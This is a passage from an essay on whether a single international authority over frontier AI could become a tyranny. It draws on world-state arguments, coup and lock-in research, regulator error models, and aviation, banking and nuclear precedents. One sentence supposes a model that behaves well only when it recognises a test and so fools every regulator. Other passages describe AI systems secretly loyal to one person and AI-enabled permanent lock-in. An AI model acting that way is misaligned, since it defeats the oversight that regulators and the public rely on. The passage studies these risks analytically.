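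Somin's argument about exit is strongest for people who can leave. Governments now turn away many of those who most need refuge, and some tyrants don't let their subjects leave. But a divided world also affects people who stay. Somin thinks the example of the West helped end communism in Eastern Europe, and that competition for trade and skilled workers gives governments a reason to try better policies.

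He also calculates how small risks accumulate. If a democratic world government had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance that it would become one within a century would be about 63 per cent. He mistakenly gives 37 per cent, which is about the chance that it would remain a democracy for the whole century (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The corrected figure makes Somin's case look stronger, but the 1 per cent annual risk is only an illustration. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be less than 10 per cent. The calculation also covers only the first failure of democracy, and many countries have recovered from dictatorship. Whether a world state could recover without any free countries outside it matters more than how often it would fail. Somin guesses that, even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be well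 below 50 per cent, but he thinks an outcome so terrible would be worth avoiding even at much lower odds.

### What advanced AI changes

Tyrants have always needed other people's help. When the leaders of the Moscow coup of August 1991 wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building, elite units refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could free a ruler from this dependence in three ways:

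- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build an AI system could make it serve him without its users' knowledge, and the system might pass that loyalty on to the systems it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

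An international authority could become a tyranny in three ways. Its director could use obedient AI to run inspections. If it required every developer to install the same monitoring software, anyone who corrupted that software would gain access to every frontier system at once. And if it owned the only advanced AI, its leaders would have exclusive access by design.

No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, and names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters. AI could also make a coup harder, because a system trained to refuse unlawful orders might be more dependable than a frightened soldier. But this protection fails if a would-be ruler controls the training, because they can then decide which orders the system refuses.

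Surveillance used to need many people too. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees, and perhaps twice as many informers, to watch a population of 16 million. AI can read messages and recognise faces without most of that staff. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes AI as a crucial tool of repression that gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. It also finds that AI helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Leaders and activists can both benefit today because capable AI is widely available. A body that controlled all access to the best systems could reserve them for the authorities.

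The third change would affect how long a tyranny could last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, start from what has made past regimes unstable, such as foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, rebellion, and social or technological change. They then explain how AGI could deal with each of them:

1. Computers can store a detailed record of a ruler's aims, with many copies and error correction, so the aims don't fade or change with retelling.
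2. AI systems that understand those aims can apply them to new situations. An unaltered copy of an early system can check whether later ones have drifted.
3. The same systems don't age, and they can staff the police and the army. A rebellion would then need to defeat them instead of persuading them to change sides.
4. If the institution has no serious military rival, nobody outside can overthrow it.

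"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A very strong international authority over AI could meet this description, even if its founders intended only to make AI safe.

The paper claims only that such stability would be technically possible, not that anyone will choose it. It also assumes that engineers can make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it. If they can't, the ruler may lose control along with everyone else. But if the assumption holds, little supports Caplan's hope that a tyranny will end when a less committed generation of leaders takes over.

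Power could also shift without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, says in an interview introduced by Qureshi that courts, legislatures and elections developed to restrain officials who work at human speed. She doubts that they could restrain a leader with a vast and much faster AI workforce. Elections might continue but no longer decide very much. An international body would be especially vulnerable because its member governments usually take months to agree on anything.

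### How likely is rule by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published later in Forethought's newsletter under the pseudonym nonplus (November 2026), gives a more detailed estimate than Caplan's. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment, so that AI obeys whoever controls it.

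The estimate assumes that both conditions hold, so a reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance of that would get an overall chance of between 11 and 12 per cent from this source. The method combines direct guesses about each route with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Breaking a large question into smaller ones can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add evidence for the smaller guesses. The ranges around the estimates are also wide.

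Most of the risk involves a head of government. The scenarios that contribute most are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Scenarios that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

None of these routes involves an international body, but that is little evidence of how safe a powerful authority over AI would be, because none exists to capture. Creating one would add new routes and change the existing ones. For instance, its inspectors might warn democracies that an autocracy was about to overtake them. A treaty could also give a head of government a respectable reason to take control of his country's AI companies.

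### Does the case against a world state apply to AI?

Several premises of the case against a world state don't apply to a body that governs one technology. Kant worried that laws weaken with distance, but this matters little if the laws cover a few hundred large data centres. Rawls expected peoples to rebel against a world government, and Walzer expected it to impose one political culture, but people would keep their own governments and cultures under an authority that inspected chips. They could still leave a bad government, as Somin wants, though a developer could not move to escape the authority's rules. Free countries would still exist to unsettle the successors of any tyrant, so Caplan's estimate for a world with one country doesn't apply.

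If control of AI amounts to supreme power, Walzer's doubt that anyone is fit to hold such power applies to a single AI authority, and so does the worry that nobody outside the authority could correct it. A narrow mandate is a good safeguard when the subject is narrow. An authority over civil aviation, for example, cannot conquer anyone, whatever its officials want. But an authority that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to overrule governments on matters unrelated to AI.

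Somin would extend his warning to any strong form of global governance, because he thinks institutions with enough central power tend to grow into a world government without anyone declaring one. He adds that voters may not notice the danger if nobody calls the institution a government. His evidence is that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, often during crises. That tendency is real, but those governments started with taxes, courts and armies. International bodies have expanded much less consistently, and states have sometimes ignored them or taken powers back.

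The danger therefore depends on which powers the authority has. The table compares three designs.

| | Inspectorate without troops or models | Licensing body | Owner of the only advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its special power | Access to secrets | Deciding who may build | The AI itself |
| What captors could do | Steal models or falsify reports | Give a favourite a monopoly | Use the AI directly |
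| Who could resist | Any state that can expel inspectors | States with their own chips and engineers | Possibly nuclear powers, possibly nobody |
| What would make it permanent | Another party's force | A large enough lead for the favourite | The AI's own ability to defend its owners |

An inspectorate could not become a tyranny by itself, but it could help somebody else create one. Captured inspectors might falsely certify that no secret project existed while one was building a decisive lead. They might also pass a rival's models to their own government. Other states could limit the damage by checking the findings against their own intelligence and by expelling the inspectors.

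A licensing body is more dangerous because it can create a monopoly without owning anything. Whoever captured it could approve one company's training runs and cite safety problems to refuse everyone else's. Each refusal might look reasonable, and by the time the pattern was obvious, the favoured company could be years ahead. The excluded states could defy the refusals as long as they had enough chips. If the body could also cut off their chip supply, they would have to act early, before they could be sure anything was wrong.

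A ban on all large training runs would carry less risk of tyranny than selective licences, because anyone who seized the authority would have no advanced system to take over. They would have to build one, which would take time and might attract attention. Exceptions would weaken this protection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows its technical body to exempt some projects, and someone who had seized the authority would try to hide a military project among them.

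Nearly all the arguments against a world state also apply to a sole owner of advanced AI. The first step of the chain would be complete as soon as the project succeeded, and anyone trying to seize control would then need to control only the systems' instructions or the few people who set them. Forethought warns that a privately built AGI would by default answer to either the company's chief executive or its board, and that no company's constitution was written for governing political power. It tentatively prefers a government-led project. A consortium of governments would at least start with control shared among its members, but that safeguard would work only if they could stop any one member, or the system's engineers, from changing its instructions alone.

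How far ahead the AI is matters as much as who owns it. If a consortium's best model were only a few months better than what states had recently been using, anyone who seized it would gain an advantage, but not enough to control the world. States could still refuse to cooperate, and their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. The danger would be much greater if AI progress sped up after outside research had stopped, because the consortium's lead would then grow every month. A monopoly that looked harmless when governments approved it could become impossible to resist, even if its legal powers stayed the same.

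### Power is already concentrated

Advocates of a single authority can reply that power over AI would be concentrated even without one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Companies owned 80 per cent of it, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are approximate, because the catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

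Few others could afford to catch up. Mother Jones' *Number go up* (2026) puts the capital spending of eight American technology companies in 2025 at more than $400 billion. The rest of the economy is much less concentrated. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country has more than about a quarter of world income, and no company has even 1 per cent.

Those who control frontier AI also face few formal checks. The White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord names no public authority to receive their reports. Governments can be as worrying as companies. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company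 a supply chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning of how these dangers will arise.

This reply shows that rejecting an authority would not keep the risk of tyranny near zero, but it does not show that creating one would lower the risk. The companies and governments that hold power over AI now are also rivals. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, but Anthropic could keep selling to other customers and challenge the department in court. Abroad, Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. With a lead that small, neither country has much chance of dictating to the other unless progress suddenly accelerates.

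If an authority prevented every route that involves only a company's leader and created no new ones, nonplus's estimate of 23 per cent would fall to about 15. Most of the remaining risk would involve heads of government, who would appoint the authority's leaders and command the forces behind it. An authority could reduce that part of the risk only by letting governments check one another. Foreign inspectors, for example, might discover that a president had private access to a system that his own legislature knew nothing about, and they could report it without having a model or an army. A joint monopoly would weaken such checks by merging the companies and national projects that now limit one another.

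## How one regulator's mistakes spread, and what several can correct

An honest, competent and independent international authority could still misjudge a danger. If every developer had to rely on the same flawed safety test, the authority would have no other results to compare, and might discover its mistake only after it caused harm. With several regulators, one might notice the problem sooner. But a company might need approval from only one of them, in which case a single regulator's mistake could allow the release of a dangerous system. Whether more regulators make the world safer therefore depends a great deal on how they combine their decisions.

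### Who has to say yes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how an organisation's structure affects its errors when the people judging projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares hierarchies, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, in which it goes ahead if anyone approves it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, in which at least *k* of the *n* members must approve.

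These names can be misleading in world politics. A hundred sovereign states of equal rank would form a hierarchy in this sense if each could veto a new AI system, and a polyarchy if a company needed permission from only one of them.

If each member approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, and they judge independently, the chance that at least *k* of them approve it is

*h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

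where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

Sah and Stiglitz wrote about firms, so applying the formula to AI regulators goes beyond their work. As an invented example, suppose each regulator wrongly passes a dangerous system 10 per cent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 20 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Chance of passing a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe system |
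|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 10% | 20% |
| Three regulators, one permit is enough | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Three regulators, two must agree | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Three regulators, all must agree | 0.1% | 48.8% |

If all three regulators must approve a system, a dangerous one gets through only when all three make the same mistake (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which is a hundred times less often than with one regulator. But a safe system then needs three correct judgements, so it is approved only 51.2 per cent of the time. If any one approval is enough, a dangerous system is nearly three times as likely to get through as with a single regulator. Requiring two approvals out of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single regulator does. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually not the best way to organise decisions.

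The best rule depends on how much harm a wrong approval does compared with a wrong refusal. If one in every hundred systems is dangerous, requiring unanimity instead of a majority would block about 1,400 more safe systems for each extra dangerous one it stopped. That would be absurd for chatbots that sometimes give bad financial advice, but easy to justify for systems that might end civilisation, unless some of the blocked systems were needed to protect people from other dangers.

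The model also assumes that all the decision-makers want the same thing, but governments often have different goals. A government with a veto could block a rival's safe system to catch up, or demand something in return for its approval, so requiring unanimity might block far more than 48.8 per cent of safe systems.

The rule for combining decisions matters more than the number of bodies. A single authority could set up three teams and require all of them to approve each system. If the teams judged independently, this arrangement would be as safe as three regulators with vetoes. But independence would be harder to achieve inside one organisation, where the same director hires all the teams and can let them know which answer is welcome.

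In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A very capable leader of such a system can do a lot of good by choosing other capable people, but a poor one can presumably do as much harm. A world authority might therefore be better than most national regulators on average and still regulate badly for a decade. If an irreversible catastrophe happened in that decade, good regulation in other years could not undo it.

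### When everyone makes the same mistake

The 0.1 per cent figure assumes that the three regulators' errors are independent. If they all made exactly the same errors, the chance would still be 10 per cent, even with unanimity.

Even a partly shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of having several regulators. Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous systems have a flaw that the common test cannot detect, and each regulator also makes independent mistakes, so that it passes 10 per cent of dangerous systems in total. About 5.01 per cent of dangerous systems would then get past all three regulators. Adding a hundred more regulators that use the same test could not bring that below 5 per cent.

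Several AI regulators could easily make the same mistakes. They may hire from the same few companies, use the same published tests, and depend on developers for information about how a model was trained. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could then fool all of them. For their judgments to be independent, at least some regulators would need to design their own tests, keep them secret, and have enough access to the model to run them.

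### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful test because countries share much of the work of approving aircraft, but each can ban an aircraft from its own airspace. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, one faulty sensor led the flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

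China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had originally certified the aircraft, told other regulators that day that it was still airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union suspended flights on 12 March, while the FAA said its review gave no basis for doing so. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft later that day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

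If the FAA's decision had applied worldwide, the aircraft would have kept flying for about two more days. Nobody can say whether there would have been another crash in that time. The FAA might also have waited longer if so many other regulators had not already acted.

In the FAA's defence, other regulators acted before they had firm evidence that the two crashes had the same cause. If the causes had been different, the groundings would have been an expensive false alarm, like a veto on a safe AI system. But after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that the aircraft might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had issued new instructions for pilots and allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on a fix.

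The earlier history is less favourable to having many regulators. Regulators around the world had approved the aircraft before the first crash, but most relied largely on the FAA's certification. The FAA had delegated much of that certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had not assessed the software as a complete system.

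After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, other regulators did more of their own checking. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, and Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021. Both let pilots silence a distracting false alarm, which the FAA had not done. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023, although politics may have contributed to the delay. Regulators' ability to disagree with the FAA was most useful once they stopped taking its judgement on trust, which they did only after the crashes.

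### Shared bank rules before 2008

Banking shows how a common rule can make the institutions under it more alike. The first Basel accord, issued in July 1988, was meant "to secure international convergence" of the rules on bank capital, according to *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2015). Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses. The accord required less capital for assets that regulators considered safer.

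For example, a bank needed $8 of capital for an ordinary $100 business loan and $4 for a $100 home loan. By the mid-2000s, an American bank needed only $1.60 for $100 of top-rated securities backed by home loans, so with the same capital it could hold much more of these securities than of the loans themselves.

*Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (Romano, 2019) argues that common international banking rules encouraged banks in many countries to buy the same kind of asset, and that their demand helped the market for riskier mortgages grow. When American house prices fell in 2007, lenders couldn't tell which banks held bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing short-term loans. Banks sold assets quickly to raise money, which pushed prices down further. The losses spread well beyond the United States because foreign banks had bought the same kind of asset. In January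 2007, commercial banks were behind 714 billion dollars of short-term dollar borrowing backed by such assets, and foreign banks accounted for 412 billion of it.

This is good evidence that banks in different countries had similar exposures, but weaker evidence that the accord caused them. Low interest rates and misplaced confidence in credit ratings also made the securities attractive. Canada applied the same accord, and none of its big banks failed. It also limited how much its banks could borrow in total, however safe their assets looked. This national rule, based on a different idea of what could go wrong, may have partly protected Canada's banks from the accord's mistakes.

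Romano argues that the benefits of different rules could well outweigh their drawbacks, though she doesn't claim that they would prevent every crisis. One benefit is learning which rules work better. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *The systemic risk of international financial regulation part 2* quotes her as saying that a common regime makes this harder because it discourages countries from experimenting. A common rule is also slow to change. Negotiators took from 1999 to 2004 to agree on a second accord, and the United States adopted its final version only in December 2007, after the crisis had begun.

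Romano does not want regulators to stop cooperating. She points out that securities regulators have different national rules and still help each other with enforcement. Her earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, proposes a way for countries to experiment within the Basel framework.

Banks can also be too similar to one another, whoever regulates them. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, criticised the third Basel accord for ignoring this. AI developers could also become too similar if a licensing authority made one safety method the easiest route to approval, because they would have a strong reason to adopt it and neglect the alternatives.

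### Ostrom on many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, made the best-known case for spreading decisions across many centres. A polycentric system, as she uses the term, has many units that act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, applies the idea to a problem that many people think only a global authority can solve. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

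1. The standard theory of collective action predicts that people will not restrain themselves for the common good unless an outside authority makes them.
2. Field studies and experiments contradict this. Many groups that share a fishery, a forest or another resource make their own rules and keep to them, especially when their members trust one another.
3. Cutting emissions also has local benefits, such as lower fuel bills, so cities and families have reasons to act before there is a global agreement.
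4. Different places try different policies and can learn from each other's results.
5. A global agreement may take decades, and it can be badly designed.

Conclusion: governments and communities should act at many levels instead of relying on a global solution.

Ostrom supports her last premise with cases where a large body's mistake affected many people. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the cod were close to collapse. The Canadian government relied on its own model of the stock, which scientists later found to be flawed. The cod collapsed in 1992, and the government had to stop the fishing. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, companies could earn credits for destroying a greenhouse gas called HFC-23. The credits were so valuable that manufacturers produced more of the gas to destroy it. Buyers paid over 4.7 billion euros for reductions that should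 have cost about 100 million.

She isn't against global policies, and says both successes and disasters have happened at every scale. She also lists the weaknesses of acting separately. Emissions can move to places with looser rules, some governments contribute nothing, and companies face conflicting requirements. Inspectors may be unqualified or overworked.

Her argument supports having many AI regulators for harms that stay fairly local. If one country lets employers use AI to screen job applicants and another forbids it, both can see what happens and change their minds. Her argument is much weaker for loss of control, because some of its premises don't hold there. A city that cuts its emissions reduces the problem a little even if others do nothing, but careful AI developers may give the world very little protection if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe. Rival powers may also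 have little trust in each other. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a polycentric system for AI with checks among citizens, states, companies and AI systems, but they say their proposals presuppose liberal democracies with market economies, which leaves out China.

### Failures that cannot be corrected

An article from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics uses fisheries to illustrate how separate experiments can reduce risk. If one set of rules for all the fisheries on a coast has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, dividing them into two systems reduces the chance that fisheries fail along the whole coast to 1 in 100. According to the article, this works only if the systems are relatively separable, so that fish can disappear from one bay without disappearing from the next.

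With the same figures, though, the chance that at least one of the two systems fails rises from 10 to 19 per cent. For fisheries, division is usually still worthwhile, because the managers of the bay that fails can learn from the one that didn't. But if a failure anywhere would destroy both, dividing them nearly doubles the risk. A pandemic made with AI or an AI system that escaped human control could cause destruction everywhere, even where regulators had been right.

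Ostrom says that every policy can contain errors and that learning requires trial and error. Aviation regulators learned about the 737 MAX because investigators could study two crashes, and bank supervisors learned from a crisis that most governments and banks survived. We have no such record for irreversible, civilisation-scale catastrophes, so cases like these can make correction look easier than it would be in general.

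Regulators could get some warning from smaller accidents, but only if the causes resemble those of a catastrophe and there is time to change the rules before a more capable system makes the lessons out of date. An AI system that failed only after it became strong enough to resist correction might give no useful warning.

A sole regulator would have as little chance as several to learn from an irreversible mistake, so this problem doesn't favour having only one. Regulators need to find such an error before any of them permits the system. Having several can help if they examine a system independently and each can stop it. Letting each country try its own policy would help much less, and one of those policies could allow the disaster.

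### Lessons from older institutions

A regulator that survives its mistakes must still be able to correct them. Cihon and colleagues studied how older international institutions handled this and other problems, and drew from that history six considerations for and against centralising AI governance.

| Consideration | Does it favour centralising? | Historical example | Possible effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
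| Political power | Yes | WTO trade rules also influenced environmental treaties | A strong body could act early on forecasts of new dangers |
| Efficiency and participation | Yes | Hundreds of environmental agreements made it costly to attend meetings and file reports | Civil society groups may not be able to afford every forum |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | A round of tariff talks took 8 months in 1947, while the one that began in 1986 took 91 | AI could change faster than a body's rules and mandate |
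| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Military powers may resist strict rules |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Campaigners took a landmine ban out of a slow UN forum and won the Ottawa Treaty | Changing forums could speed up rules on autonomous weapons or weaken them |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades | Loose coordination might come too late |

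The six considerations are not equally important, so two yeses, two noes and two that depend on design don't amount to a tie. For catastrophic risk, an institution's ability to notice and correct its mistakes matters far more than saving money on meetings.

History doesn't clearly show whether one authority or several would correct mistakes better. Cihon and colleagues think powerful central institutions can be brittle, because the features that make them stable also make them hard to change. But separate institutions can leave a mistake in place for a long time too. From 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators were trying to reduce such gases at the same time, yet governments took almost thirty years to agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons under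 the ozone treaty. Having several institutions didn't help much when each had a different job and none could settle the conflict.

They also see a risk of regulatory capture under either arrangement. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but with several bodies, powerful companies and states can afford to send people to every forum while smaller ones cannot.

Cihon and colleagues say little about the most advanced AI. They note that international law did not clearly cover "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A central body could specialise in it and in other high-risk uses of AI, such as cyberwarfare. This might prevent states from delaying urgent rules by moving between forums. But such machines might also change the risks so quickly that the body's mandate no longer covered them.

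"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" warns that locking in an inadequate structure could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An institution that collapsed in public could discredit better proposals for years. One that survived without achieving much might be worse, since governments could use its existence to argue against a replacement. A group of separate institutions would fail in the same way only if all of them failed at once.

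That last comparison is reasonable for the survival of institutions but not for the prevention of catastrophes, because nine of ten AI regulators could work well while the tenth approved the system that caused a disaster. The warning about lock-in is stronger, because it applies even if the central body starts with good rules. An authority could set a sensible limit on computing power and find a few years later that better algorithms had made it useless. If changing the limit required a new treaty, the old limit might stay in force long after everybody knew it was wrong.

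Cihon and colleagues suggest renegotiating regularly, writing rules as general principles, adding new parts to an institution gradually, and setting a date when its powers expire unless members renew them. An expiry date makes a bad institution easier to remove, but it also lets one reluctant state end a good one if renewal must be unanimous. For an authority that prevents catastrophes, it would be safer to let the detailed rules expire and keep the basic duty to submit to inspection.

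In 2020 they recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflicted, coordinated or filled gaps before centralising further. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, describe two risks in today's arrangements: competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split technical standards, and new global mechanisms could prove hollow. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI with strategic uses. It argues that rival military programmes and export controls are not overlapping attempts to govern one issue, so better coordination between institutions would not reconcile them.

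Cihon and colleagues accept that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. The IMF, the World Bank and the WTO may owe much of their strength to the support of the United States. States with a technological lead have mostly opposed a convention on cyberwarfare and bans on autonomous weapons. If they opposed an AI authority too, it might have neither the power to prevent a catastrophe nor the flexibility to learn from its mistakes.

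## Whether such an authority can be created and enforced without conflict

A global authority over frontier AI can work only if the states developing the technology agree to follow the authority's rules, or if other states force them to. Both routes are dangerous. Developers may rush to finish risky work before the rules take effect. A treaty may reassure the public even though it leaves out the states that matter most. One power may also start a war by trying to force another to join.

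France and China hurried to finish testing nuclear weapons while a complete test ban was being negotiated. France ended its own moratorium in 1995 to carry out six more tests, and China kept testing until July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. An AI company that expected a cap on training would have a similar reason to start its largest run early.

The nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force, because negotiators required 44 named states to ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. Most states have kept to it anyway. In the 25 years after 1998, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear bomb.

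### Strict rules or many members

The trade-off Cihon and colleagues describe between breadth and depth matters more when a few states have most of the capacity to do harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that each state contributes to the risk in proportion to its computing power. A strict treaty that cuts its members' contribution by 80 per cent but attracts only states with a tenth of the world's computing power lowers the total risk by 8 per cent. A loose treaty that cuts its members' contribution by only 20 per cent but covers nine tenths of the world's computing power lowers it by 18 per cent.

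The first case is close to what would happen if every state except the two leaders joined. In the catalogue of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, the United States and China together had about 90 per cent of the computing power. Even 8 per cent may be too optimistic, since developers could move their work to a country outside the treaty, and the most cautious developers would lose ground to the rest.

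Smaller states have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. In theory, their governments could refuse to supply a power that stayed out of the authority. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and both the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on the United States for their security. They seem much more likely to withhold supplies from China at Washington's request than to withhold them from the United States.

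The leading AI powers have to be members of such an authority, so they can demand major concessions for joining. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on that model would bind all countries except those most likely to build superintelligence.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to put a dangerous technology under one authority began less than a year after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb.

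1. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of control.
2. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson, an American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, own and run every plant that could make material for bombs, and license harmless uses such as medical research. It would also spread its plants among many countries. If a state seized those on its soil, the others would see it happen and have perhaps a year to respond.
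3. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the Commission. He kept the authority and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working.
4. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.
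5. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test it had planned earlier.
6. At the end of December the Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Security Council still had to act, and there Moscow had its veto. The talks dragged on without result, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

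The Soviet Union objected partly over the veto and partly over ownership. Most UN members voted with Washington in 1946, so to Moscow an authority run by majority vote looked like an American-led body that would own Soviet mines and send its staff around Soviet territory. The order of steps made this worse, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. The Americans would also have kept their knowledge of how to make them in any case. Gromyko's version had the opposite defect, since it asked the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

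Acheson thought that Baruch's clause on punishment only gave Moscow a reason to refuse. Punishing a great power means war, and a voting rule doesn't make that war easier to fight. This seems right, but a gentler plan might have failed too. As David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build the bomb, and it is hard to believe he would have given it up for a promise of shared control.

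The plan also shows how an attempt to create an authority can become a reason for war. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for disarmament, argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and threaten war if it refused. He reasoned that a war before Moscow had the bomb would be less terrible than one afterwards. Anyone who thinks that an AI monopoly is the only safe outcome, and that the chance to impose it will soon pass, could reason the same way.

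Such an authority would in some ways be easier to create now than in 1946. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly to surrender, since both can build advanced systems. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also gives each of them a veto, which removes the Soviet Union's objection to Baruch's plan. But this means the Council could never punish either founder, so the treaty gives up what Baruch wanted most, which was punishment that no country could veto.

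### Who enforced the later agreements

States eventually settled for a weaker nuclear authority than the one proposed in 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material to check that governments don't divert it to weapons, and reports violations to the UN Security Council. It doesn't own any mines or power plants.

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check the material it had declared. During the same period, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency discovered how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. The agency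 has since asked states to accept wider inspections under a new protocol, but they are free to refuse. AI inspectors who could visit only declared data centres could be deceived in the same way.

Twelve years later, the opposite error occurred in Iraq. The agency reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and found no such programme either. Good inspections don't help much if the enforcers ignore the findings.

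The International Atomic Energy Agency caught North Korea early, in 1992, when its measurements showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 the US government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, commanders expected a war to cause some 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The government made a deal instead, which froze the known plutonium programme for eight years and then collapsed. After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, the Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea had tested missiles and a bomb in 2006. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored those sanctions.

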